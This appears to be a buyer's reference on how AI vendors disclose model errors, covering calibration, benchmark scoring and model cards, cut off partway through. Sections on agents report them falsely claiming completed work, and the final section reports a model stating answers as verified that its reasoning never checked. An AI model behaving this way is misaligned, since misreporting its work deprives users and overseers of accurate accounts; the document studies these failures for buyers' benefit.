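# What AI vendors tell enterprise buyers about when their models fail, and what buyers should demand

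## What confident failure is, and where a buyer might read about it

Many organisations now buy software built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. These models sometimes give wrong answers, which often read just like right ones. They also make more errors on some tasks than on others. A tool may, for example, summarise typed English letters well but scanned handwriting badly. A buyer has good reason to want to know which tasks a tool does badly before signing, and might look in the developer's published test reports, the product manual, the contract and, for public bodies, the rules on what suppliers must disclose.

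An insurer might buy a tool to summarise claims. A claim file can hold photographs, receipts, lawyers' letters and medical records that run to hundreds of pages. The tool turns the file into a page of text, and a claims adjuster, the employee who works out what the insurer owes, starts from that page. Such purchases are becoming common. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), a study by the European Union's insurance authority, found that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers surveyed already use generative AI, though most of them only in trials. The risk they named most often was hallucinations, meaning invented or inaccurate output. EIOPA also noted that they rely heavily on outside suppliers.

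In TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026), Sandy Avina, a former adjuster and insurance consultant, described two ways such a tool goes wrong. A smudge on a lawyer's document can cause a hallucination, and a summary that omits an important detail from a medical report can lead to a wrong payout. Customers often do not know that software caused the mistake and may blame the adjuster. These accounts come from a trade that is losing jobs fast, so they are better evidence of how the errors happen than of how often they happen.

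An example with invented numbers shows why the missing signal matters. Suppose the tool summarises 1,000 files, 20 of the summaries lack a fact that changes the payout, and reading a file in full takes half an hour. If the tool marks those 20 as doubtful, checking them takes ten hours. If it marks nothing, the insurer can either reread all 1,000 files, which takes 500 hours and defeats the purpose of buying the tool, or pay 20 claims wrongly. But if the tool marks 400 files to catch the same 20, checking them takes 200 hours, and after a few weeks the staff will probably stop looking.

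The same difference appears in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied AI systems that handle bookings and refunds, and points out that a crash, a refusal or a handover to a human at least shows that the problem is still open. After a false success message, the customer leaves satisfied and the refund never arrives. Even errors that somebody catches take time to clear up. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which programmers challenged a false claim and the software then admitted it. Each case took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded machine time to sort out. The machine time excludes the time programmers spent reading and thinking between messages, and neither average covers errors that nobody noticed.

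### The terms

A *confident error* is a wrong answer, or a false report of finished work, given without any signal of doubt, such as a hedge, a warning or a low confidence score. The term describes the output, regardless of what goes on inside the model or any intention to mislead.

The alternative is *abstention*, where the model declines to answer or answers that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading freely downloadable model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Part of their explanation is that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that admits uncertainty, and developers tune their models to do well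 on such tests.

A tool can also state how confident it is, rather than answering flatly or abstaining, but the stated confidence is useful only if it matches the results. This match is called *calibration*. If a tool is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A tool can be well calibrated over all its work and still badly calibrated on one part of it. Suppose the claims tool attaches "90% sure" to its summaries of both typed reports and handwritten notes, but is right 95% of the time on the typed reports and 60% on the notes. Its average accuracy may look respectable, but the 90% figure misleads the adjuster about the handwritten notes, which is where she needs it.

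Handwriting in that example is a *failure condition*, a describable circumstance in which errors become more frequent. Such a condition may be a subject, a type of input, a language, a document's length or the setting in which people use the tool. Rarity is another, and Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason for it. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should have an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least a fifth. A *weak area* is a subject or task on which a model is known to err more than its average suggests. An *error profile* breaks down how often a model errs, in what way and under which conditions.

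### Three kinds of confident error

Confident errors differ in what a person must look at to find them.

Some errors are false statements about the world that a model produces from memory. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and two also named the wrong university. None of the models had searched the web. The claims tool would make this kind of error if it added a legal filing deadline that no law contains. Checking the file wouldn't reveal the error, so somebody would have to look up the law.

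A misreading of a supplied document is different, because the evidence is already at hand. A summary may add claims that the document doesn't support. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI summaries of clinical trial records, annotators scored 51 summaries from one (a clear violation) to three (fully faithful). The average score for avoiding unsupported claims was 1.55, the lowest of six measures, compared with 2.73 for the handling of statistics. The sample is small, but it suggests that a buyer who spot-checks only the figures in a summary will miss the more common fault of unsupported claims.

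A summary may also alter what the document says. Under the scoring guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), annotators check whether a model changed, weakened, corrected or avoided a claim in the source, even if the claim is false. Insurers have a practical interest in this rule. If a summary makes a claimant's implausible account of an accident sound plausible, the adjuster loses a reason to investigate.

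Omissions are the hardest misreadings to notice because there is no sentence to compare with the source. Automatic checks may miss them too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for a checker in production use on AI-written clinical notes. Under these instructions, information that is in the transcript but missing from the note is not an error and must not be flagged. A note that omits the patient's allergy could pass such a check, and a vendor could still truthfully say that it checks every note for faithfulness.

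False reports of finished work come from *agents*, which are models connected to tools such as files or a booking system. An agent carries out a task in many steps and then describes the result. Advani describes an airline agent that announced a refund of $686 when the database held no record of one. In a case from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. Some of the reported work may be real. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that edited a program and announced that the missing database tables would now exist. It had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

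In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of error from hallucination because it is checked against the agent's own record of its actions. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, and counted a file as opened if the model had received even one line unique to it. Even by that lenient rule, the agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs. In their final responses, the agents disclosed the gap in about a fifth of those incomplete runs, did not mention it in 27.5%, and claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Agents that made the false claim also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

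Such reports are much more common in some settings than in others. In Advani's data, they made up just under half of all failures in airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check for itself whether anything had changed. One such setting is too few to establish that the customer's checks caused the difference, but it gives a buyer a reason to ask who or what, apart from the agent, confirms that a job is finished.

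Buyers can learn little about one kind of error from evidence about another. A developer may accurately report that its new model gets fewer trivia questions wrong, but the insurer's tool works from supplied files, so the insurer needs to know how often a summary adds, changes or omits something. If the tool also sends payments, the insurer needs to know how often it reports a payment that never went out.

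### From developer to buyer

The insurer is the *buyer*, and it seldom deals with the *developer*, the company that trained the model. A cloud platform runs the model on its own computers and rents out access. An integrator adds the software that reads scans, the model's standing instructions and the screens that adjusters see, then sells the result as a product. Whoever sells the product is the *vendor*. One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft and Google, for example, both develop models, run cloud platforms and sell finished products.

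| Who | Part in the claims tool | Documents it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and tests the model | Model card, system card, research papers, announcements of test results, usage policy |
| Cloud platform | Runs the model and rents out access | Service documentation, notes on suitable use, terms of service |
| Integrator or other vendor | Builds and sells the finished tool | Product manual, answers to the buyer's questionnaires, sales contract and service levels |
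| Buyer | Puts the tool to work on real claims | Tender requirements, acceptance tests, its own log of errors |

A *model card* is a developer's summary of a model's purpose, test results and limitations. A *system card* is a longer report on a model together with its safeguards and tests, usually published at release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a car's engine and argues that companies that build on a model or adopt it need to know about the whole car. In the example of the smudge on the lawyer's letter, the developer may have tested its model on clean text, but the integrator's scanning software turns the smudge into a wrong digit, and the model then writes a fluent sentence around that digit. No test of the model alone would have found this error, and the integrator cannot see what the developer trained the model on, so each has only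 part of the error profile.

Buyers can't rely on a document's title to know what it contains. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed current practice in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their models, Google emphasised model cards, and Microsoft issued "transparency notes" for its Copilot products. Meta had 22 system cards, but they mostly explained how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), test results appear inconsistently across leaderboards, model cards, research papers and company blogs, so readers cannot reliably compare them or tell what a given report leaves out. A buyer who finds nothing about failure in one document therefore can't conclude that nobody measured it.

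### Where model cards came from

The idea that developers should publish a model's performance under different conditions is older than today's chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. The proposal borrowed from electronics datasheets, which give a component's performance under different test conditions. It was a response to face recognition systems whose errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned women, a problem discovered only after the systems were in use.

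Their template has a "Factors" section for whatever might change a model's performance: groups of people, the instrument that captured the input, and environmental conditions such as poor light. The developer is supposed to list the factors likely to matter and those it tested, explain any difference between the two lists, and give results "broken down by the chosen factors", singly and in combination. A sample card for a smile-detection program showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups. The template also has room for uses to avoid, and one suggested entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

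So the original model card was meant to include much of an error profile. It had no heading for calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence deserves trust. The confidence intervals that Mitchell and colleagues requested show how precisely a tester has measured an error rate. They also wrote for models with one job; as *EvalCards* (2025) observes, their guidance predates general-purpose models. A developer can quickly list the likely conditions of use for a smile detector, but must select among them for a model that people use for tax advice, medical notes and insurance claims.

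### Four levels of specificity

The scale below ranks documents as different as a system card and a sales contract by how specific they are about failure. We devised it for this reference, and it isn't based on any law or industry standard. The sample sentences are invented and all describe the same claims tool.

1. A general warning. "Summaries may contain errors. Please verify important information."
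2. A named weak area. "The tool is less reliable on scanned handwritten medical records."
3. A measured error rate under stated conditions. "In a test on 1,000 scanned handwritten medical records in English, 9% of summaries omitted or altered a diagnosis, a date or an amount."
4. Such a rate with confidence data and advice on use. "Of those 1,000 summaries the tool marked 800 as high confidence, and 4% of these were wrong; it marked 200 as low confidence, and 29% of these were wrong. Have an adjuster read the original record whenever the mark is low."

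The level measures how much a buyer would learn from a statement if it were true. A precise figure can still be wrong, or come from files unlike the buyer's own. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

With only the level 1 sentence, the insurer can either check every summary or trust them all. With level 2, it knows which records are at risk, and with level 3, it can estimate that 90 in every thousand such records will have faulty summaries. With level 4, it can plan its checks. Reading the 200 low-confidence records would catch 58 of the 90 errors, and the insurer could then decide whether the other 32 are acceptable.

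## How confident errors are measured

A statement at level 3 or level 4 needs a test to support it. Typically, a tester asks a model a fixed set of questions, and a grader, often another AI model, uses an answer key to mark each response as right, wrong or an abstention. The number a buyer sees depends on how the tester scores these three outcomes.

### Why models guess

When a test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing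 useful.

Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination would carry little weight beside them. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a stated target such as 75%. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is:

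*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it loses 0.2 points on average and should abstain. If the target rises to 90%, the penalty becomes nine points, and the model with an 80% chance loses one point on average by answering.

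Some school examinations have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should also state the target. Otherwise, whether a model that abstains often outranks one that rarely does depends on which penalty the tester happened to choose. A stated target also allows a check they call behavioural calibration, in which the tester runs the same questions at several targets to see whether the model abstains more as the target rises. At a 90% target, fewer than one in ten of the answers it gives should be wrong.

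The scheme penalizes all wrong answers equally, which is a limitation for buyers. A date that is one day out loses as many points as an invented medical diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that a penalty based on real harm would vary too much between uses to work in a public test. An insurer testing a tool for its own claims can base the penalty on its own costs.

### One test, three error rates

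Suppose two models each face the same 1,000 questions. Model A rarely abstains, while model B abstains on almost a third of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 280 | 80 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 320 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 28% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 28.6% (280 of 980) | 11.8% (80 of 680) |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 93.3% (280 of 300) | 20% (80 of 400) |

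A buyer who looks only at accuracy will choose model A, which gets 70% right against model B's 60%. All three error rates favour model B, but by very different margins, and a vendor could call any of them the "hallucination rate". Errors as a share of all questions show how many wrong answers to expect per thousand questions. Errors as a share of attempted answers show how far to trust an answer the model gives. Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly measure how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one.

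That last rate can get worse while the model gets better. A model C with 900 right answers, 80 wrong ones and 20 abstentions would give as many wrong answers as model B and 300 more right ones. Yet its rate would be 80%, four times model B's, because the denominator includes only the 100 questions it did not answer correctly.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had yet measured on its knowledge test, 67.2%. The model's hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for the earlier Fable 5. The firm defines this rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not get right, so Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of all questions, against about 22% for Fable 5. A reader who didn't know the denominator could take 72.6% for the share of all questions the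 model got wrong, which is about three times the actual figure.

### AA-Omniscience

Those figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test whose original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out ambiguous ones. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the energy content of a ton of coal coke. The model gets no search engine or documents, and its instructions tell it to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

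A grading model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the numbers in each group, the test reports:

- accuracy: *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate: *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score: 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. On this measure, model A from the table would score 42 and model B would score 52.

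When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with slightly lower accuracy but less guessing.

Scores have since risen sharply. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy and now has 3,000. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those rounded figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A buyer could therefore choose a different model depending on which metric it uses.

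A model can also easily get a low hallucination rate by knowing little and abstaining often, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the earlier version, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that abstained from every question would have scored zero overall and come fourth out of the 36 models in 2025.

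Models with similar net scores can also have very different hallucination rates. On the earlier version, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, but press reports put Astra's hallucination rate at about 51%, well below Fable 5.1's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. A buyer can't compare 2% with 51% without knowing which questions OpenAI asked and what denominator it used.

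The results may also come from more than one model. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a fallback, which passes questions flagged as unsafe to an older model. This happened in about 8% of tasks across its tests. The label on Fable 5.2's current score shows that it also ran with a fallback. Buyers may see different results if their supplier sets the product up differently.

Artificial Analysis also breaks the scores down by domain, but scales them against the other models tested. A buyer can use them to find a model that does relatively well on law, but not to find its error rate on legal questions.

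### SimpleQA Verified

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, another widely used test of recall, made up of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in the key and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, corrected the key and balanced the topics. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong. The revised test therefore separates strong models well, but its error rates are a poor guide to how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

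Haas and colleagues use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. (A harmonic mean is an average that lies closer to the smaller number.) Models A and B would get 70.7 and 71.4, almost a tie, although A gives three and a half times as many wrong answers. The F1 score also leaves some reason to guess, because answering one more question raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 in 2025, so a guess with a 28% chance of being right was enough to raise its score on average.

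Later reports use other scores. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy alone does not show whether the remaining 27.9% were wrong answers or abstentions. Epoch AI, which publishes results for the same questions on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, went further in August 2026. It now tells models that the exercise is "a guessing game, not a test" and that a wrong answer carries no penalty.

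Epoch AI made the change because models differed so widely in how often they declined to answer. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With the new instruction, the average rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. This allows a fairer comparison of models' knowledge, but removes nearly all the information about whether they decline questions they can't answer correctly. The drop also shows that a one-sentence instruction can nearly eliminate abstention. A buyer whose integrator has told the model always to give a helpful answer should expect more confident errors than a test with a cautious instruction would suggest.

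The grader can also affect the numbers. Haas and colleagues had an automatic grader mark the same replies ten times, then read the replies whose marks varied most. Half-answers were a recurring problem. For example, a model asked how many years a television character had worked in his department replied that the programme never gives the exact number but that it was a very long time. If the grader treats this as an attempt, it counts as a wrong answer and is included in the hallucination rate as an error; otherwise it counts as an abstention.

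AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified both test memory, whereas the insurer's tool works from files. MLCR-AA is closer to the insurer's use because it asks questions about long, scattered medical records of the kind claims staff review. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 60 questions, and an answer passes if at least two of three AI judges find it complete and free of any claim that contradicts the record. The pass rate counts both omissions and contradictions as failures, so an insurer more worried about one of them would need separate counts.

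### Measuring calibration

The rates above count every attempted answer equally. If a tool attaches a confidence figure to each answer, a tester can also check whether the figures are accurate and whether they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, two tools might each answer 100 questions and get 74 right. Tool X gives 95% confidence for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 60% confidence for the other 40, of which 20 are right. Tool Y gives 74% confidence for every answer.

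*Expected calibration error* measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For tool X, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 5 percentage points in the larger group (95% stated, 90% right) and 10 in the smaller one (60% stated, 50% right). The weighted average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Tool Y has an error of zero, because its stated confidence is always 74% and it is right 74% of the time. Tool Y is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help an adjuster decide which answers to check because they are the same for every answer.

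Averages can also hide the conditions in which a tool fails. Suppose the claims tool that always reports 90% confidence handles 600 typed reports, of which it gets 95% right, and 100 handwritten notes, of which it gets 60% right. It gets 570 + 60 = 630 of 700 right, or exactly 90%, so its expected calibration error is zero, even though its stated confidence is 30 points too high for handwritten notes. The buyer would see this only if the tester calculated the error separately for each type of document.

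The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between a tool's confidence in each answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one, so confident errors raise the score far more than doubtful ones. Tool X scores 0.160 and tool Y 0.192, so X ranks above Y. This reverses their ranking on calibration error and matches their usefulness.

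But the Brier score also falls when the questions are easier. A tool that assigns 95% confidence to every answer, and is right 95% of the time, scores 0.0475 even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Brier scores are comparable only when the tools have answered the same questions.

The most useful result for planning checks is often a *risk-coverage curve*, which plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. The tester ranks the answers by confidence and calculates the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. For tool X, the error rate is 10% if the buyer accepts only the 60 most confident answers and 26% if it accepts all 100. The buyer cannot use tool Y's confidence figures to choose 60 answers, so the expected error rate remains 26%.

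| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 7 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| Error rate on all 100 answers | 26% | 26% |
| Error rate on the 60 most confident answers | 10% | 26% (no ranking) |

The curve also changes the comparison between models A and B. Model B answers 680 questions and gets 11.8% of them wrong. Suppose model A gives confidence figures and the tester discards its 300 least confident answers, of which 220 are wrong. Model A then has 60 errors in 680 answers, or 8.8%, which is lower than model B's rate. If most of the discarded answers are right, model A remains worse. A buyer can't tell which is the case from the right, wrong and abstained totals, so a model that abstains more by default isn't necessarily the safer purchase.

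### Where a confidence figure comes from

All these measures require a confidence figure from the tool. One way to get one is to ask the model. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, instructs the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. This takes little extra computation and works with any model, but the score is also generated text and can be wrong like the rest of the response. A model that gives 95% for every answer may have learned only that people often write such numbers.

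Another method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the tester can read off the probability of "A", "B", "C" or "D". Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an older model. The charts show that these probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after the later stage, which used reinforcement learning. Buyers almost always get a model that has been through both stages.

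Outside multiple choice, token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to an accident having happened on 26 March, but is equally likely to write "26 March" or "March 26". Each version then has a probability of 45%, which understates the model's 90% confidence in the date. In a full page of text, the same content can be worded in so many ways that the probability of any one version is close to zero.

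A tester can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but all ten replies were "2" or "3", so at least five of the wrong answers matched. Repeating questions also multiplies the cost of running the tool.

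All of these methods require someone to decide what the confidence applies to. This is obvious for a date, but for a one-page summary of a claim, "90% sure" could mean that each sentence has a 90% chance of being right, or that the whole page does. If a page has 20 sentences, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 12%. A vendor that offers confidence scores for summaries should say which it means.

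### Getting it right every time

A tool that answers correctly in a demonstration may fail on the same question the next day. To measure this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, asked 18 models each of 544 questions six times in *Humanity's First Exam*. Most people find the questions easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. People working alone got 90.8% of the originals right, typically in about a minute.

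On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which is how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in all. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, dropped from 93.4% to 73.7%. Refusals triggered by safety filters account for 2.5 points of that drop, because Kelly and colleagues count a refusal on an easy question as a failure.

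The scores fall so far because every sampled answer must be right. A model that gets a question right in five of six attempts has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but if the tester picks four of those attempts at random, all four will be right only a third of the time. If errors fell purely at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure of 86% is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question could expose errors on those it sometimes gets right, but on those it always failed, the model might give the same wrong answer each time.

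The errors also cluster by type of input. Of the wrong answers, 73% were visual mistakes, mostly about where something was in a picture or how many objects there were. Partly hidden objects repeatedly caused errors. An insurer whose claim files include photographs of damage has reason to test those separately from the letters. Within a type, though, failures were hard to predict. When one of the better models failed on a family of four near-identical questions, it usually got only one wrong. A vendor could truthfully name "counting objects in photographs" as a weak area and still be unable to say which photographs will cause an error.

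Scores also depend on the setting that controls how long a model reasons before answering. When the researchers turned it from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, the strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only three on vision tasks. Longer reasoning costs more, so an integrator may choose a lower setting than the one the developer used for its published scores.

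Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model fails at everyday work. An AI judge read one wrong reply for each question a model had failed, and found that the reply hedged or offered an alternative in 19% of cases. A second judge found this in 13%. By either count, more than four in five of these replies were confident errors. The first judge found hedges in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. However, the judges didn't examine right answers, and if a model hedged just as often when it was right, its hedges wouldn't help an adjuster choose what to check.

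## What developers' model cards and system cards say

A buyer can check any card for answers to the same six questions. How often does the model get facts wrong when it answers from memory? How often does it misstate a document the user supplies? Does it accept false premises (untrue assumptions built into a question)? How often does it report unfinished work as finished? Does the developer give a calibration figure? Does the developer advise buyers when not to rely on the model?

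Anthropic's cards contain a good deal of information about when its models fail, but much of it only compares a new model with an older one. Google's cards for its Flash models contain very little. OpenAI has published usable error rates, and it disclosed one of the most specific failure conditions of GPT-6 Astra in a separate report after the model's release.

### Facts from memory

Anthropic measures recall with the public questions from AA-Omniscience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports a net score of 0.49, meaning right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 49 per 100 questions. Accuracy is 11% higher than for Opus 4.8, and the hallucination rate is 6% higher. Anthropic shows the rates themselves only in a chart and doesn't specify whether these increases are relative or in percentage points.

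If these figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 gives 110 more right answers and 60 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions than Opus 4.8, and abstains 170 fewer times. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, as in the net score, Opus 5 scores 50 points higher. If a wrong answer loses three points, as under a 75% confidence target, Opus 5 scores 70 points lower. An insurer that would rather have a blank field than a wrong date might prefer the older model for this kind of question.

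Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar trade-off. (These are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity.) The model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error, so a buyer who checked only that score would see almost no change. Artificial Analysis's figures for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 show a similar pattern.

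OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a test closer to ordinary conversation for GPT-5.2, a model now a year old. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI ran thousands of prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access check the replies. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of individual claims were wrong, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. These figures can both be true of the same replies. If errors fell at random and every wrong claim were a major error, a 0.8% error rate per claim would put a major error in about 5.8% of responses with seven or eight claims each. The larger figure, about one response in 17, is the one that matters to an adjuster, because she reads whole responses.

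A newer model can make more major errors than the one it replaces. In the same figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking made a major error in 8.8% of responses, up from 7.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking. These are level 3 disclosures, which give a rate and a test setting. But the rates are averages across whatever people ask ChatGPT, and probably few of those requests involve 300-page medical files.

Google's cards have a section on known limitations. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, updated in September, this section says the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". (A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many products.) For more information, the card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, which repeats the sentence and refers them to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card. That card also repeats the sentence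 and refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. According to Creative Collaboration's *Google won’t say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026), a reposted news article, the 3.5 card doesn't mention hallucinations at all. A buyer who follows every reference reads four documents and gets a level 1 warning. The limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) consists only of a reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

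One detail in the 3.8 Flash card is more useful. The model's training data runs to March 2026, but in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025. This is nearly a level 2 statement, because it describes when the model is likely to give outdated answers. For instance, if a state changed a filing deadline in mid-2025, the model might give the old one. But Google doesn't name the domains, so an insurer can't tell whether state insurance law is among them.

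Google promised more than this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it agreed to disclose its models' limitations and their appropriate and inappropriate uses (Fortune, 2025). At the time of Fortune's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. Google has since published one, and by late November 2026 the index on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed more than 50 cards. The only Gemini 4 model listed was Gemini 4 Argon. The index had no entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

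### Confident answers without support

In the executive summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. To find these cases, Anthropic looked for replies that were not supported by the model's thinking text, which is the working that models like Opus 5 write out before they reply.

The evidence came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Software built on Opus 4.8 summarised Anthropic's records of about 1.5 million attempts across thousands of training environments, then summarised the summaries to find recurring patterns. Claude models also read about 400 records in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. The clearest worrying pattern was overconfident final answers.

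In one record, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it didn't analyze the pattern and only remarked that the typical answer to such puzzles is B. It then replied with B and explained that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as though it had checked. Less often, the reply differed from the answer the model had reached in its reasoning. When asked to score how likely some code was to compile, the model repeatedly arrived at 0.85 in its reasoning but replied with 0.82, without explanation.

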